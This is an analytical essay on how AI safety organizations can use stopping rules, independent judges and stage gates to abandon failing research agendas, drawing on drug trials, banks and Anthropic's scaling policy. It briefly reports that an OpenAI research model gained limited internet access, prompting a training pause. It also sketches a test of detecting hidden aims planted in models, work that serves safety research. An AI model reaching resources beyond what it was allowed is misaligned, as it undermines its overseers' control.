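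Companies with drugs in Phase III did not respond to rivals' failures in Phase II. Krieger's model offers a reasonable explanation. A company's estimate of its chance of success is

p = u × public signal + (1 − u) × private signal

Here u is how uncertain the company still is about its own drug. Suppose the public signal and the company's own estimate both start at 30 percent, and a rival's failure cuts the public signal to 10 percent. A company with u = 0.6 lowers its estimate to 18 percent, while one with u = 0.1 lowers it only to 28 percent, because it has learned more from its own trials. Attachment to an old project would also make late-stage companies ignore bad news, so the data can't separate the two explanations.

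An AI safety team can learn from other teams' failures in the same way. Smith and colleagues cut back their work on SAEs partly because others had found that SAEs did poorly at different tasks. But AI safety organizations have no general duty to disclose failures. MIRI kept its 2017 research program private, so outsiders could learn that it had failed but not much about why. Most of Greenblatt's work on "is" and "was" was never published, so others who wanted to explain whole behaviors couldn't build on it. But he studied only very small models, so it is unclear how much publishing the work would have changed.

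Drug companies are not fully open either. Krieger found what he called "zombie projects", which companies kept listing as active long after the work had apparently stopped. Companies also have little obligation to publish detailed findings, and when they do publish, the paper may appear years later. Until then, rivals may not know whether a drug failed because the whole approach is wrong or because of a side effect specific to that drug.

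A careless negative result can also do harm, by persuading others to drop an approach that would have worked if executed better. Organizations can reduce this risk by publishing what they tried, how the best simple alternative performed, and which of their own choices might explain the failure. Redwood's account of its injury classifier listed the team's likely mistakes and the changes it would make next time, so readers could judge whether adversarial training itself had failed or only Redwood's first attempt at it.

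## Stopping rules set in advance

Even when a bad result reaches the director, she can decide that it doesn't count, on the grounds that the test was unfair or the measure never mattered much. A stopping rule is supposed to prevent this by having her and her board agree, before any results arrive, on what would count as failure and what they will do about it.

Such a rule counters several causes of delay. When the director writes it, she has no failure to defend yet, and if she later closes the agenda, she can see it as keeping a promise. She compares results with a fixed number, so past spending doesn't affect the decision. Bad news is also less likely to get lost, since a board that expects a result on June 1 will notice if none arrives. But the rule doesn't remove her private benefit from continuing, because she still loses her job if the agenda was all her organization did. Nor does it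 correct a threshold that she set too low out of optimism.

### Whether people obey their own rules

In a 1992 laboratory experiment, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw compared ways of getting people to stop investing in a failing product. Setting minimum targets reduced escalation when missing them was supposed to lead to a change of policy. Making a bad outcome less threatening to the person who had backed the product also helped, as did telling people that others would judge how they made the decision. Telling them that others would judge the outcome tended to increase escalation.

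The accountability result has not replicated. Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, followed the original procedure as closely as they could and found no effect. They found none in a second attempt either, with more participants and a stronger form of accountability. A board may still have good reasons to judge its director on her reasoning, but it shouldn't expect this to prevent escalation. The replications tested accountability, so they don't affect the result on minimum targets.

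*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) reports controlled experiments in which senior executives showed a strong bias toward continuing with failing new products. The experiments tested five decision aids. Giving executives better information or having them write their own stopping rule at launch helped little. Committing them to a predetermined rule helped much more, and bringing in a new decision-maker helped slightly more than that, but none of the aids removed the bias completely.

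*Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) reports that some of the executives ignored the rule they had written. The paper's own experiment suggests how a well-meaning person can do this. Participants judged a proposed product and later received bad news about it. Those who had liked it at first tended to stay with it even if they had little responsibility for the launch. They also gave less weight to a factor, such as market share, when the news about that factor was disappointing. Similarly, an interpretability team that gets a poor score may sincerely come to think that the score was never very important.

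A stopping rule that names the measure in advance makes this change of mind visible. Biyalogorsky and colleagues recommend stopping rules that use objective data, though they warn that their findings come from a single laboratory study.

### Futility stopping in clinical trials

Medical researchers have the most developed stopping rules. In a large trial, statisticians often analyze the data before all the patients have finished. If the treatment has little chance of success, they can recommend stopping the trial for futility, which spares patients a treatment that probably doesn't work and frees money for something else.

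They often decide by calculating the conditional power, which is the chance that the finished trial will succeed given the results so far:

CP = Φ((B + θ(1 − t) − 1.96) / √(1 − t))

Here t is the share of the planned data already collected. B is z√t, where z is the treatment group's lead over the control group, in standard errors. The trial succeeds if z is above 1.96 at the end. θ is the expected final z if the treatment has the effect the researchers assume, and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given number.

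Suppose researchers designed a trial to have an 80 percent chance of success if the drug works as they hope, which makes θ about 2.80. Halfway through, z is 0.5, so B is 0.354. If the drug works as they hope, the bracket is (0.354 + 1.401 − 1.960) / 0.707, or −0.29, and the conditional power is 39 percent. But if the effect seen so far is the true one, θ is 0.71 and the conditional power is 4 percent.

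| z at the halfway look | Conditional power if the drug works as hoped | Conditional power if the trend so far continues |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 76% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 4% |
| −0.5 | 10% | less than 0.1% |

Suppose the rule is to stop when conditional power falls below 20 percent. With an interim z-score of 0.5, the researchers would continue if they calculated conditional power from the effect size they originally assumed, but stop if they calculated it from the current trend. An enthusiastic team will usually find the original assumption more convincing, so the rule has to state which assumption to use as well as the threshold.

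In many large trials, a data monitoring committee of doctors and statisticians who are not running the trial applies the stopping rule. They can see which group is doing better, while the company and the investigators cannot, and they advise the company whether to continue. Futility rules are usually non-binding, so the committee may recommend continuing even when the rule is met if it sees a good reason. Statisticians therefore calculate the risk of a false positive as if nobody would follow the futility rule.

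A stopping rule set in advance can still go wrong if it relies on a false assumption. In March 2019, Biogen stopped two trials of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, after a futility analysis that assumed the drug had the same effect in both. Later data showed that one of the trials had met its main goal. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the drug in 2021 against the view of its outside advisers, and Biogen dropped it in 2024, so it is still unclear whether stopping the trials was a mistake.

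Most AI safety agendas have no measure comparable to a z-score, and their teams see their own results every day. But a safety institute could write down a threshold, state which assumption it will use, and let outsiders see the interim result first.

### Stage gates

Many companies manage new products through stage gates, a series of reviews that a project must pass before it gets money for its next stage. Each gate is supposed to stop weak projects before they become expensive.

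Klingebiel and Esser (2020), in *Stage-Gate Escalation*, examined how the phone maker Sony Ericsson allocated money to its projects, and found that projects could escalate within its stage-gate process. At the early gates, nobody knew enough to refute a project's business case. Later, when better information was available, managers were focused on finishing the project and less inclined to update the case. When they did revise a case downward, the extra attention from the rest of the organization seemed to make them less likely to end the project. Klingebiel and Esser found the same three patterns in data from a second company.

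*Stage-Gate Escalation* draws on real spending decisions, but it describes companies that had gates and can't show whether they would have done worse without them. In the last and most surprising pattern, a bad review can lead senior people to take an interest in a project, offer help and propose a rescue plan, so the team leaves the meeting with more support than before. Something similar could happen at a safety institute if a missed milestone led the board to spend a day discussing how to save the agenda.

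Gates can also discard good projects. *Get fat fast*, a paper on surviving such reviews, raises this possibility for projects whose workload people usually underestimate at the start. Research agendas are often such projects.

Klingebiel and Rammer (2021) found in *Optionality and Selectiveness in Innovation* that companies that drop projects during development run more projects, and more varied ones, than companies that don't. They also tend to make funding decisions in sequence, employ managers responsible for the whole portfolio, and reward people for abandoning projects efficiently. These differences don't prove that any one practice works, but they suggest that a gate works better when the people deciding have other projects to fund and something to gain from stopping.

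### Anthropic's promise to pause

An organization can also rewrite a stopping rule before having to follow it. The best-documented example in AI is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of conditional commitments on catastrophic risk. Although the policy governs model development rather than a research agenda, its conditional commitments are themselves a safety strategy, and they included a stopping rule.

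Anthropic's first version, from September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that grew stricter as models became more dangerous. The company accepted that it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Earlier that year, in *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic had promised to sound the alarm if alignment proved intractable. In a slightly less bleak case, it said, the response could include halting AI progress while researchers worked on the problem. Anthropic warned that the signs of either case might be sudden and hard to spot, and said it should assume it might be in one of them until it had enough evidence otherwise. It named no test or date, so an employee who concluded that alignment was failing could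 not point to a missed threshold. The later policy set thresholds for dangerous abilities, but these don't measure whether alignment research is working.

Anthropic then changed the policy repeatedly. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records these changes among others:

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Replaced tests specified in advance with a case, argued each time, that a model is far enough from a threshold | The best tests changed too quickly to fix in advance |
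| March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one | Dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels |
| May 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider from the thieves its ASL-3 security had to stop | Few employees could steal a model, and theft wasn't the main danger |
| February 2026 | Ended the commitment to pause regardless of what competitors do | If careful developers pause alone, careless ones set the pace |
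| July 2026 | Revised the threshold for AI that automates AI research | The threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize" |

Each reason is plausible on its own, and some of the other changes made the policy stricter. In 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for AI research and development. In 2026 it began to require regular public risk reports and gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, the power to request outside reviews of them. But Anthropic narrowed the security standard in May 2025, the same month it put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect and had to meet that standard.

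When Anthropic (2026) announced the 2026 rewrite, it said the policy had led it to build better safeguards, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But it had found the thresholds far more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the results didn't show that they were dangerous either. A longer laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

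Anthropic also blamed the need for safeguards that no company could build alone and a political climate hostile to regulation. It said it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Some of them now think that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee replied that the company could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The employee acknowledged that readers could easily have taken the policy for a binding promise. A commenter on the post's LessWrong version wrote that Anthropic staff had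 told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund prefer a company that is honest about its constraints to one that leaves in place a promise it won't honor. They also worry that other companies will now weaken their own commitments.

The employee seems to be right about the text, and the commenter about what people believed. This difference matters because a conditional commitment is useful mainly because others rely on it. Anthropic's argument about competitors is reasonable, but a company that wanted to continue for commercial reasons could make the same argument. Anthropic did at least change the rule openly, and before any threshold had forced it to pause.

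The rewrite can also be seen as de-escalation. Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would persuade other companies and governments to act. It concluded that this had mostly failed and publicly gave up that part of its strategy. Critics see the decision as Anthropic loosening the limits on its main business.

Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, still commits Anthropic to delaying development in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace the company's whole research staff at competitive cost or that have dramatically accelerated AI progress. Anthropic will delay if it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker.

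One sign of that acceleration would be a doubling in the rate of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. That sounds very similar, but METR may measure progress differently, and Anthropic decides whether it has crossed its own threshold. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose any changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

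### The pauses of 2026

Between August and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work. None of the pauses appears to have followed a threshold written in advance.

Axios reported in August that OpenAI was stopping some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks, and its headline said the company would also rewrite its safety rules. From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* described this pause and the more formal rules OpenAI introduced as part of its response, including a review before a model moves from research to use by staff.

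On November 30, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next frontier model by six weeks to work on safety and security. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei announced both steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and said that no incident had prompted the delay.

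The delay seems to fit a clause Anthropic added in April 2026, under which it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations its commitments don't cover. This leaves the company's leaders to decide whether to pause and to judge when they are satisfied. Outsiders can't check that last judgment as they could check a number.

A voluntary pause lets leaders respond to a danger that nobody foresaw when writing the rules, and Anthropic's delay was stricter than anything its policy plainly required. But outsiders can't count on another. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the announcement came amid mounting criticism from AI safety advocates and that the company's shares rose. A written trigger would be most useful when critics are silent and a delay would be expensive.

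### A specimen rule

A safety institute could write a stopping rule for its own agenda on a single page. The example below, for an imaginary interpretability team, uses the kind of test that supporters and critics of an agenda might agree on. It also includes a comparison with simpler methods, which Google DeepMind's team found informative.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | Our method can tell whether a language model has a hidden aim. |
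| Test | An outside group prepares 40 models and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to plant a hidden aim. We give one verdict per model. A separate team does the same with the best simple method it can find. |
| Date | We deliver 20 verdicts by April 30, 2027, and the other 20 by September 30, 2027. |
| Threshold | We get at least 32 right, and at least 4 more than the simple method. |
| Early stop | If we have 13 or fewer right in April, the test ends and counts as a miss. |
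| Judge | Three people who did not choose this agenda and do not report to its director. |
| If we miss | Hiring stops that day and the agenda closes after 60 days, unless the judges grant one extension of three months. |
| Staff | Everyone keeps their salary for six months and has first claim on jobs in the fallback. We publish what we tried. |
| Changes | Only the judges can change this rule, and only before April 30. Earlier versions stay public. |

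Whoever writes the rule should check how often it would give the wrong result. A method that is right 85 percent of the time would get at least 32 verdicts right in 86 percent of tests, while one that is right 70 percent of the time would do so in 11 percent. The comparison with the simple method would make passing harder for both.

The early stop uses conditional power. A team with 13 right in April needs 19 of the remaining 20. Its chance of getting them is 18 percent if its method's true accuracy is 85 percent, and 0.2 percent if it is the 65 percent seen so far. With 14 right, the chance at 85 percent accuracy rises to 40 percent. The rule therefore stops the test only when the team has less than a one in five chance even at the accuracy it assumes. A method with 85 percent accuracy would trigger the early stop only about 2 percent of the time.

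The promise to staff addresses the private benefit that a threshold alone does not remove. The institute should set aside money for the promise when it adopts the rule. The choice of judge is a large enough question to need separate treatment.

Public goals at AI companies already contain several of these parts. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes a February 2026 goal to build an internal system that would match or beat everyone in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, at finding them. The goal had a target date of January 1, 2027, a planned comparison and a stated "moderate confidence" of success. Anthropic reported completing it on October 6. But the company judged its own result, and the goal did not specify what would happen if the company missed it.

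### Unpredictable research and gamed thresholds

Researchers may object that nobody can schedule a discovery. Anthropic warned that progress on its jailbreak goal might be hard to predict, but it still set a date and met the goal early. One success on a fairly concrete problem doesn't prove much about harder ones. A more theoretical agenda may have no useful test for several years, and a fixed date could end it just before it produced results.

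A missed threshold can shift the burden of proof from the board to the team instead of ending the work, so that the team has to show why it should continue. This would help in the specimen case, where a method that is right 85 percent of the time would still miss the score of 32 in about one test in seven. If the team discovers that the outside group's training failed to plant the aim in six of the models, the judges can check this and allow a new test. If the team says only that it feels close to a breakthrough, the judges have nothing to check and should let the agenda close.

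To get an extension, the team should have to explain the miss, name a new test, and state what result would make it give up. It should get only one extension, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends for exploratory projects. The judges should decide whether to grant it, because the director may be too eager to ask. In Feldman and Wong's experiments, bad news made people feel that they ought to act, and applying for more time is a way to act.

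A team can also game a threshold by choosing one it is almost sure to pass, or by tuning its method to the test until the score no longer means much. Tuning is harder if outsiders prepare test models that the team has never seen. To catch an easy threshold, the institute can ask the team and a skeptic to write down separately the chance of passing. If both say 95 percent, they will learn very little from a pass and should choose a harder test. If the team says 80 percent and the skeptic says 15, the board will learn something from either result.

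## Giving the decision to people who did not choose the strategy

The example stopping rule gives the decision to three people who did not choose the agenda. The argument for this began with Staw's experiment, in which students gave less money to a failing division if they had inherited it than if they had picked it. Someone who inherits an agenda can call it a failure without admitting a mistake of their own.

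Bringing in a newcomer removes only some of the causes of delay. She may still hate to see past spending wasted, and she may lose her own job if the agenda closes. If she is a colleague of the people who chose the strategy, she will probably read the evidence much as they do. In Boulding's experiments, a new decision-maker reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

### When banks changed their lenders

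Banks are a good place to test the idea because a bad loan leaves records. A bank that expects a loss on a loan sets money aside for it (a provision) and later writes the loan off, meaning it stops counting the loan as an asset. Managers have some discretion over when they do each, so a manager who doesn't want to admit that a loan was a mistake can delay both.

In *Escalation at the credit window*, Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years. Turnover among senior executives predicted both provisions for loan losses and write-offs of bad loans. Provisions and write-offs did not predict turnover, which suggests that the old executives had not lost their jobs because of the bad loans.

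This is evidence from real banks that newcomers admit losses more readily, but it doesn't show that they judged the loans better. A new executive has a selfish reason to recognize losses early, because people will blame her predecessor for them and her own later results will look better. Some of the loans the newcomers wrote off might have recovered.

In *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008) studied a large multinational bank in Argentina, where they could compare lenders' judgments with what happened to the borrowers. Each loan officer rated her business customers every month on a scale that began at 1 for the safest. The bank recommended that an officer hand over each customer after three years, so her chance of losing a customer jumped at the end of the third year, however well the customer was doing. The researchers compared her ratings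 with those that other banks gave the same firms.

Over the first two years, the officers' ratings became more optimistic and less informative. At the end of the second year, firms rated 2 were as likely to default as firms rated 1. At the end of the third year, when a handover was close, firms rated 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default. Officers' reports became more informative even for customers they ended up keeping, so the prospect of a successor was enough to change them. Computer-generated ratings based on the same firms' accounts and repayment history showed no such pattern.

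The officers had good reason to hide bad news. An officer who downgraded a firm in the third year later managed about 15 percent fewer firms. If her successor exposed the problem instead, the damage to her career was two to four times as great, so an officer who expected a successor was better off reporting it herself. The oldest quarter of officers did not change their reports as a handover approached, presumably because their reputations were already settled.

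A safety institute could use the same pressure without replacing anyone. It could announce that an outsider will independently assess the agenda on a fixed date, and ask the director to submit her own assessment a week earlier. A director who expects the outsider to find a problem has a reason to report it first.

Such a threat works less well when nobody can check the reports. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, argue that when information is "soft", meaning that others can't verify it, managers cannot tell whether to blame the first officer or her successor for a bad outcome. Both can then make less effort, and the study found that rotation hurt performance in those conditions. Much of what a research director knows is soft, such as which of two readings of an ambiguous result is right. If an institute rotated the leaders of its agendas without agreed measures,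 the old and new leaders could blame each other for bad outcomes.

Lenders can also avoid review. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002) found that, in commercial lending, closer monitoring and new decision-makers both reduced escalation. But some lenders resisted downgrading borrowers when a worse rating would bring intervention, and escalated their commitment to them. The researchers called this intervention avoidance.

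An institute would invite the same behavior if it called in reviewers whenever a director's stated confidence in her agenda fell below 40 percent. A director whose real confidence was 35 percent could report 45 to avoid the review. The board would then be worse off than with no trigger, because it would take the 45 at face value. A fixed review date removes this temptation. Under the Argentine bank's three-year policy, an officer couldn't postpone a handover by rating a borrower more favorably.

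### How ARIA cancelled a competition

The clearest example from AI safety of someone else prompting a decision to stop comes from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research. Its Safeguarded AI program, led by David Dalrymple, set out to show that the most advanced AI techniques could produce systems with verifiable safety guarantees. One part, TA1, was to build the mathematical tools, and another, TA2, was to develop the machine learning that would use them. According to the program's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA intended to award £18 million for TA2 to one nonprofit. It had already funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals.

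In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview published in November 2025, Dalrymple says he had come to expect that he would probably select none of the teams. Every leading AI model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and METR's measurements had also exceeded expectations. He thought ordinary commercial progress would soon supply many of the abilities that the winning team was meant to develop.

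He mentioned this to Nora Ammann, the program's technical specialist, and to ARIA's chief technology officer, who asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple says it had not occurred to him that he could abandon the process so close to the application deadline. He quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

ARIA cancelled all of TA2 but kept the program, its long-term vision and TA1, which it made more ambitious. TA1's tools were originally for checking the control of physical systems, but will now also cover software and hardware verification, groups of AI agents whose work people can audit, and less formal kinds of knowledge. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a firewall, mathematically proven to work, that would protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. ARIA plans to release the tools as open source so AI companies can train their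 models on them.

Dalrymple had already reached the technical conclusion, so the chief technology officer didn't need to know more about the research than he did. Dalrymple was still about to run the competition to the end, but a colleague who was not running it could see that the remaining steps were optional. The question came up only because Dalrymple had volunteered his doubts. A director who behaved like the Argentine loan officers in their second year would not have mentioned them.

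Stopping was also easier here than it usually is. ARIA had not chosen a winner, so nobody's salary yet depended on TA2. If it had waited a few months, it would have been paying a nonprofit £18 million for one line of research, and that nonprofit would have had a strong reason to defend it. Dalrymple kept his job, and ARIA expanded the other half of his program. The teams that had written proposals lost the most. TA2 had barely begun, so it had not produced bad results. For these reasons, and because the account is ARIA's own, the case is better evidence of how a plain question can help than of how an organization gives up an agenda after years of work.

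### Consultants, devil's advocates, boards and funders

Organizations that want an independent opinion can ask an employee from another department or hire someone from outside. Loh, Coyte and Cheng, in *Is a fresh pair of eyes always better?*, compared the two in an experiment. Participants played internal or external consultants reviewing a project that showed many signs of failure but whose manager had decided to continue. Top management asked some only to check that the project had followed procedures, and asked others to report any concerns as well.

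Internal consultants who were asked for their concerns were less inclined to disagree with the manager, and less willing to report their worries, than those who were not asked. The request made no difference to the external consultants. Loh and colleagues think that internal consultants see the manager as a member of their group, and that an explicit request makes reporting her feel like acting against the group.

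Bringing in external consultants may not be enough if they are asked the wrong question. Loh and colleagues describe a 2004 study by Kathryn Kadous and Lisa Sedor in which external consultants recommended ending a failing project only when their task was to decide whether it should continue. A safety institute that asks an outsider to "review our interpretability work" may therefore get useful comments on its methods but no opinion on whether to stop. It would do better to ask whether it should close the agenda.

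A devil's advocate, whom a group appoints to argue against its own plan, is usually an insider and so is in much the same position as the internal consultants. Loh and colleagues did not test this role. It has the advantage that colleagues know the advocate is only doing what they asked, but this also lets them ignore her. She would be harder to ignore if she had to produce something they could check, such as the best simple method she could find for the team's own task. Google DeepMind's linear probe was a simple method of this kind, and it did more to change minds about sparse autoencoders than argument alone could have.

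Unlike consultants, boards have the power to stop an agenda. But board members often approved the agenda themselves, and they depend on the director for most of what they know about it. Even members who joined later may not be impartial. *Vicarious entrapment*, a 2009 study by Gunia and colleagues, found that people who feel a strong connection to the original decision-maker can escalate commitment to her decision. A founder's friends on the board may therefore defend her strategy even if they had no part in choosing it.

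Promoting an insider has the same weakness. MIRI's new chief executive had been its chief operating officer, so that change of leadership is weak evidence of what an outsider would have done. The committees that monitor clinical trials are better placed to judge whether to stop because they are independent.

A funder can compare an agenda with others it supports and can end it by withholding money. But the grant officer who first recommended the agenda also chose it, and may defend it as a founder would. A funder can avoid this by giving the renewal decision to one of the officer's colleagues.

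Splitting the decision this way may distort the first proposal. Loh and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Alexander Brüggen and Joan Luft, which found that proposers can understate initial costs more when different people make the first and later funding decisions. A founder who needs $5 million might ask for $2 million, expecting a new officer to look at the half-finished project and consider only the cost of finishing it. The second officer should therefore see the original budget and ask why it was too low.

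### The shortage of independent judges

Few people both understand an AI safety agenda well enough to judge it and have no stake in it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a field concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where researchers often have close friends and partners at other safety groups or at AI companies. Staff move between companies, evaluators and funders, and many nonprofits share the same few donors. Transformer's own main funder is one of those donors, Coefficient Giving.

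In most sciences, journals find independent judges through peer review, but much AI safety research skips it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in AI. Reviewers in computer science are also overworked, and some hand the job to ChatGPT. Researchers often post instead on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, where they get quick and detailed comments. But the commenters mostly belong to the same community, and the Forum admits only people who have earned its members' trust. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 that some researchers said they did not publish in academic venues because everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

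Adding reviewers helps much less when they share the same assumptions. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 40 percent chance of missing that an agenda has failed. If they judge independently, all three miss it only 6.4 percent of the time. If they make the same mistakes because they learned the subject from the same people, all three miss it 40 percent of the time. In either case, the board sees a unanimous opinion when all three miss it.

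An institute can find more independent reviewers among academics in neighboring fields. According to Transformer, researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods. Whether or not the complaint is fair, people who make it know the older methods well enough to judge what a new one adds. Some of them also distrust the AI safety community, so an institute should not treat their judgments as neutral.

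Supporters of rival agendas could also make the decision. They have the expertise and a motive to look for faults, but they may gain money or staff if the agenda under review closes. An institute could pair one with an academic who would gain nothing from the closure. The supply of trained people is also growing, since applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years. But many of its graduates will have learned the field from the people whose work they would be judging.

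An institute can also reduce its need for expert judgment. In the specimen rule, a statistician from any field could confirm that the outside group tossed its coins fairly, count the correct verdicts and compare them with the threshold. The institute needs an expert mainly if the team says the test was faulty. Reviewing that complaint might take a few days, and a busy academic is more likely to agree to that than to a seat on a board.

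### AI models as reviewers

Language models could ease the shortage, since they have wide technical knowledge and no career or friendships in the field. Whether they escalate seems to depend on how people use them. In the experiments by Barkett and colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini resisted escalation when it decided alone, giving a failing division only about $5 million of the $20 million available. It also resisted as an adviser: in 500 trials, it never endorsed a fictional vice-president's proposal to put more money into the failing division.

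The bias appeared when two copies of the model deliberated as equals and when the prompt gave the model an executive's personal stake in the division. With the personal stake, the model gave the failing division more than its share in about 97 percent of trials. A model that reads an agenda's record from outside the team is in a situation much like the conditions that showed little bias. A model that works on the team and discusses the results with its other AI agents is closer to the copies that deliberated as equals.

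*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) found that a sunk cost can shift a model's probabilities without changing its choice. The study tested Jev, a model that makes quick decisions and returns a choice with probabilities instead of text. It used Arkes and Blumer's investment problem, which asks whether to finish developing a plane, and a rewritten version, each with and without earlier spending. Jev chose not to invest in all 2,000 responses, whereas a large majority of Arkes and Blumer's students had wanted to finish the plane.

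| Version | Probability Jev gave to investing, with no earlier spending | With earlier spending |
|---|---|---|
| Original problem | 1.0% | 5.9% or 7.1%, depending on the order of the answers |
| Rewritten problem | 0.0% | 9.2% or 9.4%, depending on the order of the answers |

An increase of that size does not change the recommendation when the right answer is obvious. Most decisions about a safety agenda are closer, and the increase could easily change the recommendation to a director choosing between a 6 percent and a 9 percent chance of success. Imperatrice and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree. He and Liu (2025) found that models were hardly sensitive to sunk costs, while Chen and colleagues (2026) found effects that varied in size and direction with the model and the situation.

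Famous problems can make a model look more reliable than it is. Jev solved a classic probability problem correctly in all 500 responses, then got a reworded version wrong in all 500. In another task, reversing the order of two options cut its accuracy from 99.6 percent to 65.6 percent. A model that handles the airline story well may still misjudge an interpretability program, which is unlike the textbook problems.

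Institutes can test a model for sunk cost bias by giving it two versions of the same file, one with the spending history and one without it, and comparing its recommendations. They can't test a person this way, because a reviewer who has read that the program cost $8 million cannot forget it. Institutes should also reverse the order of the options and use models from several developers, since copies of one model tend to repeat the same mistake.

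Both studies are limited guides to current practice. OpenAI released o4-mini in April 2025, and Jev is built for fast judgments, so the strongest models of late 2026 may be much better at weighing a long research record. Using models as judges also raises a problem that a sunk cost test can't detect. A model's developer may benefit if a particular agenda survives, for example because it supports the developer's claim that its products are safe. Some agendas also exist to find out whether such models can be trusted at all, so a model is an odd choice to judge them.

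### What a newcomer may get wrong

A newcomer avoids the director's bias partly because they don't know what the director knows. The director may know that one experiment failed because of a software error and another because the idea was wrong, while the newcomer sees only two failures. In the worked example, a new director who treated the first missed milestone as proof of failure would lower the institute's chance of success by about three percentage points.

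Keeping the same person can also be better when an organization invests in stages to learn. Loh and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Boulding and others found this for investments that people evaluated as options, meaning that an early stage lets them decide later with better information. The person who planned the first stage presumably knows best what it was meant to test. A good handover file would state this before the result arrives.

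Newcomers may also cancel projects to make their mark. A new director gets much more credit for launching a successful agenda of her own than for completing her predecessor's. The new loan officers in Argentina were not inventing bad news for this reason, since their ratings predicted default as well as those of the officers they replaced. But a borrower who keeps paying shows that an officer was wrong to call it a bad risk. When a director cancels a promising safety agenda, nobody can show that she was wrong, because the work that would have proved it never happens.

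An institute can weaken this motive by having an agenda judged by people who will not run the next one or receive its budget. If they decide to close the agenda, they should publish the old director's best case for continuing next to their reasons for rejecting it, so that another group can pick up the work if it finds the director's case more convincing.

The old director can stay on as an adviser, so the program keeps some of her knowledge without leaving her in charge. ARIA later made Dalrymple a technical adviser to Safeguarded AI, and Ammann became its program director. Ammann set out the program's revised thesis under her own name in *Safeguarded AI*. She had worked on the program before the competition ended, so she may share some of Dalrymple's attachments as well as his knowledge.
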